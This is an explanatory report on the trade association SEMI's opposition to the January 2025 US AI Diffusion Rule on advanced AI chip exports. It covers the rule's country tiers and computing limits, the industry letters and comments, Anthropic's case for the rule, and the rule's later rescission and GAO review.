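# SEMI's opposition to the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

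## What the rule required and why an equipment association cared

SEMI, the trade association of companies that supply chip factories with equipment and materials, opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. Its main statement is a joint letter that SEMI and five other associations sent to President Biden on January 13, 2025. The letter, which the National Foreign Trade Council, a co-signer, published as *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), asked Biden to halt last-minute rules on which his officials had not consulted industry. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule's requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.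 The text stayed in the regulations, though, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended a paragraph from the rule the following January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips and the tools for making them to China. It extended the chip controls to more countries in 2023, and in December 2024 it added controls on more tools and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data.

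Those earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of a few countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), addressed large numbers of chips going to any country. BIS reasoned that training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so whoever controls the large clusters has some control over who can build the models. It also cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that didn't require a licence.

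BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. It took effect on January 13, 2025 and was published in the Federal Register on January 15. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, 2025, which was also the comment deadline. Some data centre security requirements had a compliance date of January 15, 2026.

Parts of the rule applied during the four-month grace period. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies on its web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that they could use some of the new exemptions immediately and that it would count exports against the new country limits from January 13.

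### The licence requirement and its exceptions

The rule required anyone sending an advanced AI chip to any other country to get a licence from BIS unless an exception applied. BIS defined "advanced" mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A chip was covered if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and high enough relative to the chip's area. Computers containing such chips were covered too.

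Most of these chips are made outside the United States, so BIS also had to cover foreign products. It used the existing foreign direct product rule, which subjects a chip made abroad to US law if the factory depends on US technology or on equipment derived from it. The version of that rule for AI chips had applied only to chips bound for certain countries, and BIS replaced the list of countries with the word "worldwide".

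What happened next depended on the destination, and on where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. There were three groups:

- **The top group** was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were European (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
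- **The embargoed group** was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left the strict rules for these in place and would normally refuse a licence.
- **The middle group** was everyone else. India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland were all in it.

The rule changed little for the top group. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies there receive chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. A company in Germany with a Chinese parent, for example, did not qualify.

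Each buyer in the middle group could use a different exception, Low Processing Performance, for up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. It applied only to direct sales, so distributors could not use it. Above that amount, the seller had to apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for the country from 2025 to 2027 totalled 790,000,000 TPP, and would then refuse further applications. A country's limit could double if its government gave Washington suitable security assurances, but BIS had not listed any country as qualifying when it published the rule.

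An exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing mattered more to the supply chain. It let private companies outside the embargoed group receive controlled chips for development, production or storage without a licence, and these shipments did not count toward the country limit. BIS wrote that it intended the exception to reduce the rule's effect on supply chains. Within days it narrowed the exception somewhat. A companion rule restricted both this exception and the top group's, for certain items, to chips from approved or authorised designers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025).

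### What a country limit came to in chips

A figure like 790,000,000 TPP means little until it is turned into chips. TPP is, roughly, the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which AI developers used widely in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

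That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Dividing the country limit by it gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 chips

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, gives much the same figure, "roughly 50,000 high-end AI GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). The limit counted computing power rather than chips, so a chip twice as fast would use up twice as much of it.

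A middle-group country could have more H100s than its limit of 49,900. BIS offered data-centre operators a status called validated end user, and chips that went to operators with this status did not count toward the country limit. The status came in two forms.

A *universal* validated end user had to have its headquarters in the top group. One authorisation let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, but it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in countries outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any one of them. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

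A *national* validated end user could come from the middle group. It needed a separate authorisation for each country, each with its own ceiling that rose over time. BIS set these ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

| Limit in the rule | TPP | In H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
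| One middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| The same country with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,700 |
| One national validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,700 |

By 2027 a single approved operator could hold more than six times the basic limit for its whole country, and several such operators could work in the same country. Approval required an operator to meet US government security standards for the data centre, vet staff, report regularly on where the chips were, and prove that it did not depend on advanced chips from the embargoed group. BIS could also seek assurances from the host government when an operator applied for national status. How tight the rule was in practice would have depended on how readily BIS granted these authorisations, but the rescission was announced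 before that became clear.

The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model, meaning one with unpublished weights, trained with 10^26 operations or more. By default, it would deny licences for companies from outside the top group. Published weights were exempt, as were those of closed models no more capable than the best published one, so the threshold would in effect have risen as open models improved. BIS put no new limits on customers abroad using a controlled model over the internet.

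### SEMI is not SIA

Two associations with similar names and overlapping interests opposed this rule, and their statements are easily confused. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents chip companies. SEMI represents the firms that make chipmaking tools, according to Stephen Nellis's Reuters article *Chip industry groups slam expected rules in private letter to Biden*. Each association signed the January 13 letter under its own name.

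The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also issued its own press release the same morning, *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), in which its president, John Neuffer, said the association was "deeply disappointed". In April it filed detailed objections with BIS, *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025), which called the rule "poorly calibrated" and disputed the agency's claim that most AI technology would not be subject to it. SEMI may well have agreed with these arguments, but they came from the chip companies and are not evidence of what SEMI said.

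SEMI's membership is not particularly American, which makes its interest in the rule more puzzling. John Cooney, its vice president for global advocacy and public policy, said it had more than 2,500 member companies across seven regions and described it as "pro-supply chain, pro-industry and country neutral". He was defending SEMI against the idea that it had given up on free trade by sending BIS comments on the October 2022 controls. In the same statement, he wrote that SEMI opposed unilateral actions that ignored the international nature of chip manufacturing.

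The news posts on SEMI's *Public Policy* page suggest who its members are. One reports a letter to Congress about tax credits whose signatories included Lam Research of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, GlobalWafers of Taiwan and the American arm of Japan's Tokyo Electron. Micron, which makes memory chips, also signed, so SEMI's membership is not sharply distinct from SIA's. All of these companies have their headquarters in the top group of countries, where the rule's requirements for chip buyers were lightest.

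### The stake of companies that sell tools

SEMI, an association of toolmakers, objected to the AI Diffusion Rule even though BIS did not impose license requirements on chipmaking tools in it. The entries BIS amended in its list of controlled goods cover chips, computers and related electronics, along with the software and technology for them, and the one new entry covers model weights. BIS also revised a paragraph in a section of the EAR whose title mentions semiconductor manufacturing equipment, but that paragraph deals with chips and HBM going to companies with parents in the embargoed group.

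The December 2024 controls did cover tools. BIS amended them on January 16, 2025, in the companion rule that also narrowed the manufacturing exception (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)). SEMI and its co-signers had complained about that rule in the same letter, before it was issued, and it was probably a more direct concern for toolmakers than the AI Diffusion Rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule could affect SEMI's members mainly through their customers. If Nvidia sells fewer chips abroad, it orders fewer from the factories that make them, and those factories buy less material and delay buying new machines. This is an inference from how the industry works, as the January 13 letter never mentions equipment. Its closest reference is a warning that lost market leadership would hurt US companies and "companies operating in the U.S.", a phrase broad enough to include SEMI's foreign members with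 American plants.

The size of the effect is also unclear. The rule limited where chips could go but did not cap Nvidia's total sales. If buyers in the United States and the top group had bought the chips that middle-group countries could not, the factories would have stayed just as busy and the toolmakers would have lost little. Sales would have fallen only to the extent that other buyers did not replace the lost demand from the middle group, or that customers there turned to suppliers outside US control.

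The rule could also have hurt SEMI's members through the foreign direct product rule, though this too is an inference. Chips made in a foreign factory can fall under US law if the factory uses equipment derived from US technology. Once BIS applied that principle to AI chips bound for any country, a foreign chipmaker that wanted to sell freely had a new reason to prefer machines without US technology. Few such machines exist for the most advanced chips, so any shift would have been slow, but toolmakers could have lost sales regardless of what happened to Nvidia's.

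## The complaint that the rule was rushed

SEMI signed the January 13 letter a week before Donald Trump succeeded Biden as president. The five other signatories were the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council, SIA and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council. The groups sent copies to six officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS.

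The associations did not release the letter at first. Nellis, who reported on it for Reuters, described it as private, and neither SEMI nor SIA immediately responded to a request for comment.

The associations asked Biden to order his officials to "immediately cease publication of last-minute regulations". Tom's Hardware's *In a private letter to U.S. President Biden, semiconductor industry groups blast*, a summary of the Reuters story, describes a weaker request to "reconsider" the rules. But BIS had already posted the AI Diffusion Rule when the associations wrote, and they acknowledged that it had come out "earlier today". Biden could perhaps have withdrawn it before the Federal Register printed it two days later. The more realistic target was the companion rule, which BIS had not yet issued.

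Toolmakers had money at stake in the companion rule. A source told Reuters that the rule might reverse BIS's reading of an earlier control. Under that reading, Lam Research, which sells tools to memory-chip makers in China, could earn hundreds of millions of dollars more than it had expected.

Biden did not order a stop. BIS issued both rules that week, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The companion rule's title included "Extension of Comment Period", so companies got more time to comment.

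### The argument in the letter

An agency that wants outside views before it acts usually issues either an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks for information before the agency has settled on a text, or a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments on a draft. The associations complained that BIS had done neither before it issued an interim final rule, and had not consulted industry or academia in any other way.

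They argued that the rule was therefore likely to be bad. They wrote that even careful regulations have unintended consequences, and that the danger grows with the complexity of the technology. In their view, officials who don't consult the people who make and sell chips will work from "faulty assumptions and incomplete data", and their mistakes can damage the national security they are trying to protect.

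The associations thought the timing made this worse, because Biden's officials were about to leave office and any "outright mistakes" would pass to an administration "which has had no hand in developing them".

This is a reasonable argument that errors were likely, but the associations did not identify any provision of the rule that was wrong. They had had the published text, which fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, for less than a day. Most of their objections to the procedure would apply to any complicated rule that an outgoing government issued this way.

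### What the law required

BIS had no general legal duty to propose the rule before issuing it, although the associations' complaint that agencies were acting "without following federal rulemaking processes" makes it sound as if BIS had broken the law. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, whose section 553 contains the notice-and-comment procedure, as *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, notes. Congress exempted export controls from section 553 in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so BIS did not need an emergency to justify skipping a proposal. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section, also covers sections 701 to 706, so a company that objected could not bring the lawsuit people ordinarily use to challenge an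 agency's decision.

Congress kept two checks for itself, but neither gives companies a right to comment before a rule is issued. Under the same section, the president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee of proposed amendments to the EAR in advance and explain them. The associations did not allege that Biden had failed to do this. Congress can also disapprove new rules under a separate law, the Congressional Review Act.

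An older law offers the associations more support. When Congress exempted export controls from the ordinary procedure in 1979, it also said what it expected from the agency, in a passage that is still in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section. The agency was "to the extent practicable" to propose new controls and give the public a meaningful chance to comment before they took effect. If a control had to take effect at once, Congress wanted the agency to take comments afterwards and then reissue the rule in final form. The corresponding section of the 2018 act keeps the exemption but omits this passage. The "time-honored regulatory norms" that the associations invoked were therefore real, and Congress had once written one of them into law, though only as an aspiration.

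Their claim that BIS had abandoned those norms in an "unprecedented" way is much weaker. BIS had also issued its three main chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as interim final rules, according to GAO's December 2024 report *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. BIS told GAO it did so partly to stop buyers from stockpiling chips and tools before the controls took effect.

Stockpiling is a less convincing reason in the case of the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule had a four-month grace period. Buyers would have had about as long to stock up if BIS had published a proposal in January and a final rule in May. But BIS planned to count chips exported in the meantime against the new country limits, which it could hardly have done under a proposal. A proposal would also have had no effect unless Trump's officials chose to finish it, whereas an interim final rule would bind companies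 unless those officials stopped it. That was an advantage for a government with a week left, whether or not it was the motive.

### "Immediate compliance"

The associations were wrong about the AI Diffusion Rule when they wrote that the hasty regulations "call for immediate compliance and implementation". BIS had given companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of it, and chips already in transit on May 15 had until June 16 to finish the trip under the old terms.

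In the rule's opening pages, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the delay by citing the 2018 act's instruction that export rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely". It wrote that companies would have time to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply. The associations' description better fits the December 2024 controls on semiconductor technology, which, as they noted in the same letter, had taken effect immediately, while the comment period was still open. They seem to have confused the two rules.

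The delay was still a poor substitute for consultation. Comments closed on the day compliance began, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no time to read the last ones and change the rule before companies had to comply. By mid-May its docket held 67 comments. BIS could have postponed compliance or amended the rule later, but by then companies would have spent four months preparing for the January version.

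### What consultation took place

Companies knew about the plan at least three weeks before BIS published it. On December 20, 2024, five associations wrote to Sullivan and to Jeffrey Zients, Biden's chief of staff, about "reports of a forthcoming" interim final rule. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), one of the five, published the letter as *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). ITI and SIA signed both this letter and the January one, while SEMI signed only the January letter.

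The December signatories already knew that BIS intended to limit how much computing power each country could buy. They doubted that BIS had the resources to run a worldwide licensing system, and they thought the requirements were so unclear that American companies might delay or abandon plans to expand abroad. They also sent copies to the two congressional committees that the president must notify of changes to the EAR, so both could read industry's objections before the rule came out.

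The associations feared that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including their competitors' sales, to find out whether a country had reached its limit. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put up a public dashboard on which it would keep the count itself. BIS may have always intended this, or the letter may have prompted it. Either way, the associations were arguing against a rule they knew only from reports, and a published draft would have let them drop this objection and focus on better ones.

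The five associations also complained that officials had classed the rule as "not economically significant", although the AI industry is worth many times the $200 million threshold. This is the wrong comparison, since the executive order they cited looks at the annual effect of the rule, not the size of the industry. But the rule might well have passed the right test too. At $25,000 for an H100, a price toward the low end of what buyers were paying, the loss of 8,000 sales a year would come to $200 million:

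8,000 × $25,000 = $200,000,000

That is less than a sixth of one middle-group country's limit for three years. The loss would have been smaller if customers elsewhere had bought the chips instead. The Federal Register lists the published rule as "significant", but that broader category includes rules that raise new policy questions, so the label doesn't settle the matter.

It is harder to establish whether officials spoke to companies at all. In December the associations complained of a lack of "meaningful and substantive" engagement, which does not rule out some contact. NFTC's copy of the January letter says both that there was no consultation and that there was no "appropriate" or "substantive" consultation. The milder claim is easier to believe. Officials had received objections by then, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes BIS as "unfazed by warnings" from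 the technology industry.

The administration mostly described deliberation inside the government. BIS wrote that the rule followed "extensive U.S. government consideration" of how advanced AI affects national security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that action was urgent because hostile countries were already using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as mass surveillance. It also called for work with AI companies and foreign governments on security standards as they built data centres, but this does not show that officials had consulted companies on the rule.

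Outside observers disagreed about how carefully the government had prepared the rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) credits "a broad interagency process", while Rebecca Grant's Lexington Institute commentary, *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*, calls the process "rushed". Both remarks are made in passing, and a process can be thorough within government and still leave industry out.

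In the administration's favour, part of the scheme was already public. BIS had opened its validated end user programme to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule built on that programme. But the country limits, which the December signatories attacked directly, had no earlier public version.

BIS's earlier chip rules are the best evidence that it could have consulted industry more on the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the October 2022 rule in spring 2022 and drew on public comments collected in 2018. For the 2022 and 2023 rules, they consulted an advisory committee with industry members about how to limit disruption to the market, and asked experts at companies about technical thresholds. After companies commented on the 2022 rule, BIS clarified how it classified equipment for processing silicon wafers, which SEMI's members sell.

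The agency's own account, which may be flattering, describes officials taking technical advice from industry in 2022 without first publishing a proposal. If they could do that then, the need for secrecy does not explain a failure to do it for the AI Diffusion Rule. The associations' complaint about consultation was stronger than their complaint about the form of the rule.

### Whether SEMI had complained before

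SEMI had also criticised export controls during Trump's first term, so its opposition in 2025 was not simply hostility to a Democratic administration. On August 17, 2020, the Commerce Department expanded its restrictions on sales connected with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A week later, SEMI (2020) warned that these "unilateral restrictions" would drive customers away from American technology. It said that narrower restrictions from May 2020 had already cost $17 million in sales of American products to firms unrelated to Huawei.

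In 2020 SEMI asked for practical relief, including 120 days for companies to complete orders already in production. It did not object that the Commerce Department had issued a rule without proposing it first. The AI Diffusion Rule's delay was also 120 days, and it was more generous because it covered new orders too.

SEMI was milder about the October 2023 controls. BIS issued them as interim final rules, but SEMI (2023) did not mention procedure. It mentioned "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep studying the consequences. The two short press statements suggest that SEMI worried more consistently about the United States acting alone, and that an interim final rule was not enough by itself to provoke a public protest, though SEMI may have asked for prior notice elsewhere.

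The October 2023 rules revised existing controls after a year of comments, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set up a new worldwide system in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week. A complaint about procedure also suited a joint letter, because six associations could sign it without agreeing on how many chips India or Poland should be allowed to buy.

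## The complaint about trade and the changes sought

The associations also argued that the United States would hurt its own companies by restricting exports alone. They made this argument in a few sentences of the January 13 letter, and SEMI has explained it more fully in other statements on export controls. It runs like this:

1. The United States restricts a product that other countries still let their companies sell.
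2. Customers who can't buy the American product buy a foreign one.
3. American companies lose revenue and have less to spend on research.
4. The buyers whom Washington wanted to stop get the product anyway.

In NFTC's copy of the letter, the associations warned of measures that could "cede market share to global competitors". They wrote that the "unilateral nature" of the controls could cost the United States its market leadership and make it harder for companies to innovate. They also called coordination with other countries "critical to the effectiveness of export controls", which comes close to the fourth step. But they did not name any competitors or explain how lost sales would lead to less innovation.

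SEMI had explained this in 2020, when it objected to the restrictions on Huawei. Fierce Electronics' *Major semi trade groups blast Trump crackdown on Huawei* quotes its argument that global sales are "a major source" of American research funding, so companies that lose those sales will do less research. SEMI says its president, Ajit Manocha, also warned President Trump that proposed controls could lead to the "design-out" of American technology. That loss can outlast the controls, because a customer that has redesigned its product around a foreign part has little reason to switch back.

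In its standing policy, *Trade & Export Control*, SEMI argues that when interchangeable foreign goods are available, unilateral restrictions harm companies with American operations "without effectively restricting such items to end users of concern". It wants supplier countries to apply narrow controls together, and companies to have a chance to comment before the controls take effect.

SEMI had made this argument in more detail in November 2020, when BIS asked which "foundational" technologies it should control. In its submission, *Bureau of Industry and Security*, SEMI advised against imposing a control before other countries had agreed to it, or when they were unlikely to follow. It preferred restricting particular users or uses to restricting a whole technology.

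The AI Diffusion Rule conflicted with almost every part of this policy. It was unilateral and covered the whole world, and BIS invited comments only after issuing it. But SEMI's prediction that such controls fail assumes that buyers have a foreign substitute, which was doubtful for AI chips. Because of the foreign direct product rule, a rival supplier would have needed a manufacturer that used no American technology or was willing to ignore US law, which in practice meant mainly manufacturers in China. The argument is more convincing for chipmaking tools, where American companies have strong Dutch and Japanese competitors.

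### The warning about memory chips

The associations' warning about market share appears in a paragraph about the companion rule, not the AI Diffusion Rule. They had heard that the companion rule would "even more strictly control high bandwidth memory". BIS published it three days later as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and gave companies until January 31 to comply with its new requirements.

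Most of the companion rule addressed BIS's worry that Chinese companies were ordering AI chips from foreign factories through intermediaries that lied about what the chips could do. It told factories to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip, unless BIS trusted the designer or a reliable packaging company vouched that the chip had too few transistors to be one. HBM played a small part in this test, because from 2027 a chip without it could have more transistors and still pass.

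The associations were right that BIS would tighten its controls on memory, but it did so by changing a definition. Since October 2022 it had restricted American help and supplies to Chinese factories that made advanced DRAM, the type of memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. In December 2024 it rewrote its definition of "advanced" using figures from an industry roadmap. Those figures were theoretical, and BIS found that they missed some of the memory it had meant to cover. In January it changed them:

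| Measure of an advanced DRAM chip | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell, in square micrometres | Below 0.0019 | Below 0.0026 |
| Gigabits per square millimetre | Above 0.288 | Above 0.20 |
| Vertical connections through the chip, used for stacking | No test | More than 3,000 |

BIS acknowledged that the change covered memory factories that the December definition had left out. This was probably the reversal that Reuters' source had expected, and it would have cost Lam Research sales in China. BIS listed no new limit on shipments of HBM itself among its changes. It had already restricted those in December, along with more of the equipment for making HBM, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

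In the companion rule, BIS also tried to stop foreign suppliers from replacing American ones by extending its controls on certain foreign-made items to more factories producing advanced chips, including some not yet on its blacklist. This would not have stopped every foreign supplier, because the December controls had exemptions for some countries.

### What SEMI asked for

In the January letter, SEMI and its co-signers asked Biden to stop publishing rules. They did not propose a higher limit for any country, a wider exception or a different list of trusted partners.

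Such proposals would most naturally have gone to BIS's docket for the rule, BIS-2025-0001. The Federal Register record for BIS (2025) does not list who submitted the 67 comments there. No comment from SEMI has been found, nor has a separate press release on the rule. SEMI may still have filed a comment, and members that filed their own may also have conveyed its views to BIS.

On April 8 and 9, 2025, more than 50 representatives of SEMI's member companies came to Washington for an annual round of meetings to lobby on seven topics, including export controls. SEMI's leaders met officials at the Commerce Department. SEMI wanted export rules that were "narrow and focused", with more transparency to reduce uncertainty for manufacturers. Its account of the visit does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, and tariffs received most of the attention.

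In December 2025, seven months after the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was announced, SEMI came closer to saying what it would accept. Responding to the Commerce Department's question about how to promote exports of American AI, SEMI (2025) recommended faster licensing and a role for vetted foreign companies. It also supported "risk-based licensing" to keep the technology from being diverted, so it did not object to licences as such. But it had not said publicly how it would have sorted risky buyers from safe ones under the rule.

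### SIA's detailed objections

SIA did propose changes to the rule. It filed its *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) on April 15, a month before the deadline, so that Trump's officials would have time to use them.

SIA wanted BIS to drop its new list of 18 partners and use the country groups already in the EAR. It complained that BIS had left "more than twenty NATO allies" out of the top group. The correct number is 19, but the rule did place limits on NATO members such as Poland and Czechia that it did not place on Ireland, which is not a member.

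It also objected that every middle-group country had the same limit, regardless of size. The limit of about 49,900 H100s came to one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg. SIA argued that companies would have had a reason to apply early and ask for more than they needed, and that one large cloud company could have used up a country's whole allowance. Chips at approved data centres did not count toward the limit, which would have eased the problem, but SIA thought the universal version of that approval would favour a few very large cloud companies over their smaller American competitors.

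In its most technical objection, SIA said the two January rules together could count the same computing power against country limits more than once. A chip may cross several borders as part of a wafer, then as a bare die, and then in its finished package. Because the companion rule treated many wafers and dies as AI chips, BIS could count the chip's computing power at each stage. SIA gave a hypothetical example in which 900,000 TPP of computing power was counted as 2,700,000 TPP. Countries that package chips for the rest of the world could have reached their limits without keeping any of the chips.

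The problem was probably narrower than SIA suggested. Shipments under the manufacturing exception did not count toward the limits, and the exception still covered chips from approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The double counting would mainly have affected designers that BIS had neither approved nor authorised. Still, it was a specific flaw of the kind the associations had predicted in January.

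Some of the other problems SIA raised were easier to fix. The manufacturing exception covered development and production but not repair, so a company might have needed a licence to send a faulty chip back for servicing. SIA also saw no reason to bar distributors from the small-order exception when the manufacturer already knew the final customer.

SIA also said the small-order limit was already out of date, because some members' products had become almost four times as powerful in two years. An allowance equal to the computing power of 1,700 H100s would cover only about 425 chips with four times the power. But the buyer would get the same total computing power, so this objection matters only if ordinary customers' needs grow as fast as the chips improve.

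SIA, like SEMI in its policy, predicted that customers would turn to other suppliers, even if those suppliers' technology was worse. It cited press reports that Alibaba was promoting its AI services abroad and that Huawei had announced a data centre in Egypt. These reports show that Chinese cloud companies wanted foreign customers, but not that anyone chose them because of American export controls. The Huawei report also appeared eight months before the AI Diffusion Rule.

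### The case for the rule

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, argued that China was short of computing power and was getting American chips through other countries. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a stricter rule, since it competes with Chinese AI developers and needs chips that foreign buyers might otherwise take.

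Anthropic questioned whether customers could switch to foreign chips, because it doubted that Huawei could make enough good ones. It estimated that Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and it cited an analysis that only about 20% of the units of an earlier Huawei chip were made without defects. Software for Chinese chips was also well behind.

Anthropic also said that American AI developers could not get enough chips and that the shortage would last for years. If so, other buyers would have taken the chips that the middle group could not buy, and neither Nvidia nor SEMI's members would have lost much revenue. American companies could still have lost market share in the restricted countries. SIA's worry that customers would permanently adopt a different technology would also remain, though it would concern the 2030s more than research budgets in 2025.

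The smuggling evidence is more mixed than Anthropic suggested. One of its two main cases involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million that went to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 a chip, when an H100 cost at least $25,000, so these can't have been the chips the rule was about. South Korea was also in the top group of countries, for which the rule changed little.

In the other, much more relevant case, prosecutors in Singapore, a middle-group country, alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic said were meant for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single buyer placing an order of that size would have needed a licence or special status. But Anthropic put the largest order that needed no licence at about $40 million, so smugglers could have bought roughly the same amount through ten shell companies. The company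 recognised this weakness and asked BIS to lower the threshold.

Anthropic also cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI as evidence that earlier controls had worked. American developers were increasing the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year, compared with threefold for Chinese developers. However, the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, almost a year before BIS's first AI chip controls, so something else must have contributed. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to praise American policy but said the embargo on advanced chips was his company's main constraint.

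Anthropic agreed with the rule's critics that the country groups needed changes. It suggested letting countries in the middle group buy more chips if they signed agreements to prevent smuggling and matched American export controls. It opposed pausing the rule while officials revised it, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of May 15.

### What would settle the disagreement

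Nobody can measure the sales lost to the AI Diffusion Rule, because its main requirements never took effect. The next best evidence would be Nvidia's order book from early 2025. If customers in the United States and the top group were waiting for more chips than the middle group was due to receive, the lost-revenue argument fails for the first few years. For SEMI's members, the useful evidence would be whether chip factories planned to cut or delay machine orders because of the rule.

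Whether customers would have switched depends on how many AI chips Chinese companies could deliver abroad, and at what price. SIA said export rules should rest on a "verifiable assessment" of whether comparable foreign products are available in sufficient quantities. This is the right test, but SIA's comments did not include such an assessment. Anthropic's figures on Huawei support the rule for 2025, but they are weak evidence of how long the advantage would last.

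The rule's effect on smuggling would have depended on how many of the chips that reached China came through middle-group countries in orders that it would have blocked. Smugglers could have continued by splitting their purchases. SIA pointed out that Chinese companies could also have rented chips in foreign data centres without importing any.

Later policy partly supports Anthropic on this point. In November 2026 BIS cited the risk of diversion when it required licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all of which had been in the middle group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump's officials had evidently come to think that chips were being diverted through some countries in that group, but they singled out the ones that worried them instead of putting a limit on more than a hundred.

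## From the announced rescission to the formal repeal

The Trump administration announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told his enforcement officials on May 13, 2025 not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would later publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and another replacing the rule.

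Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department "has rescinded" the rule, which was not yet true. GAO later noted that Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release but "initiated" one in a PDF dated one day earlier. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process.

BIS relaxed only part of its chip policy that day. It also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models, and on how companies could keep smugglers out of their supply chains.

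### Eighteen months on the books

In spring 2025, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and write "a more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it about two weeks later.

By then Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress gets 60 days to reject it through a special procedure. Commerce had not sent them the press release.

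On May 12, 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission was not final, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But the order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every company, and changed what they had to do. GAO therefore concluded that the order was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it.

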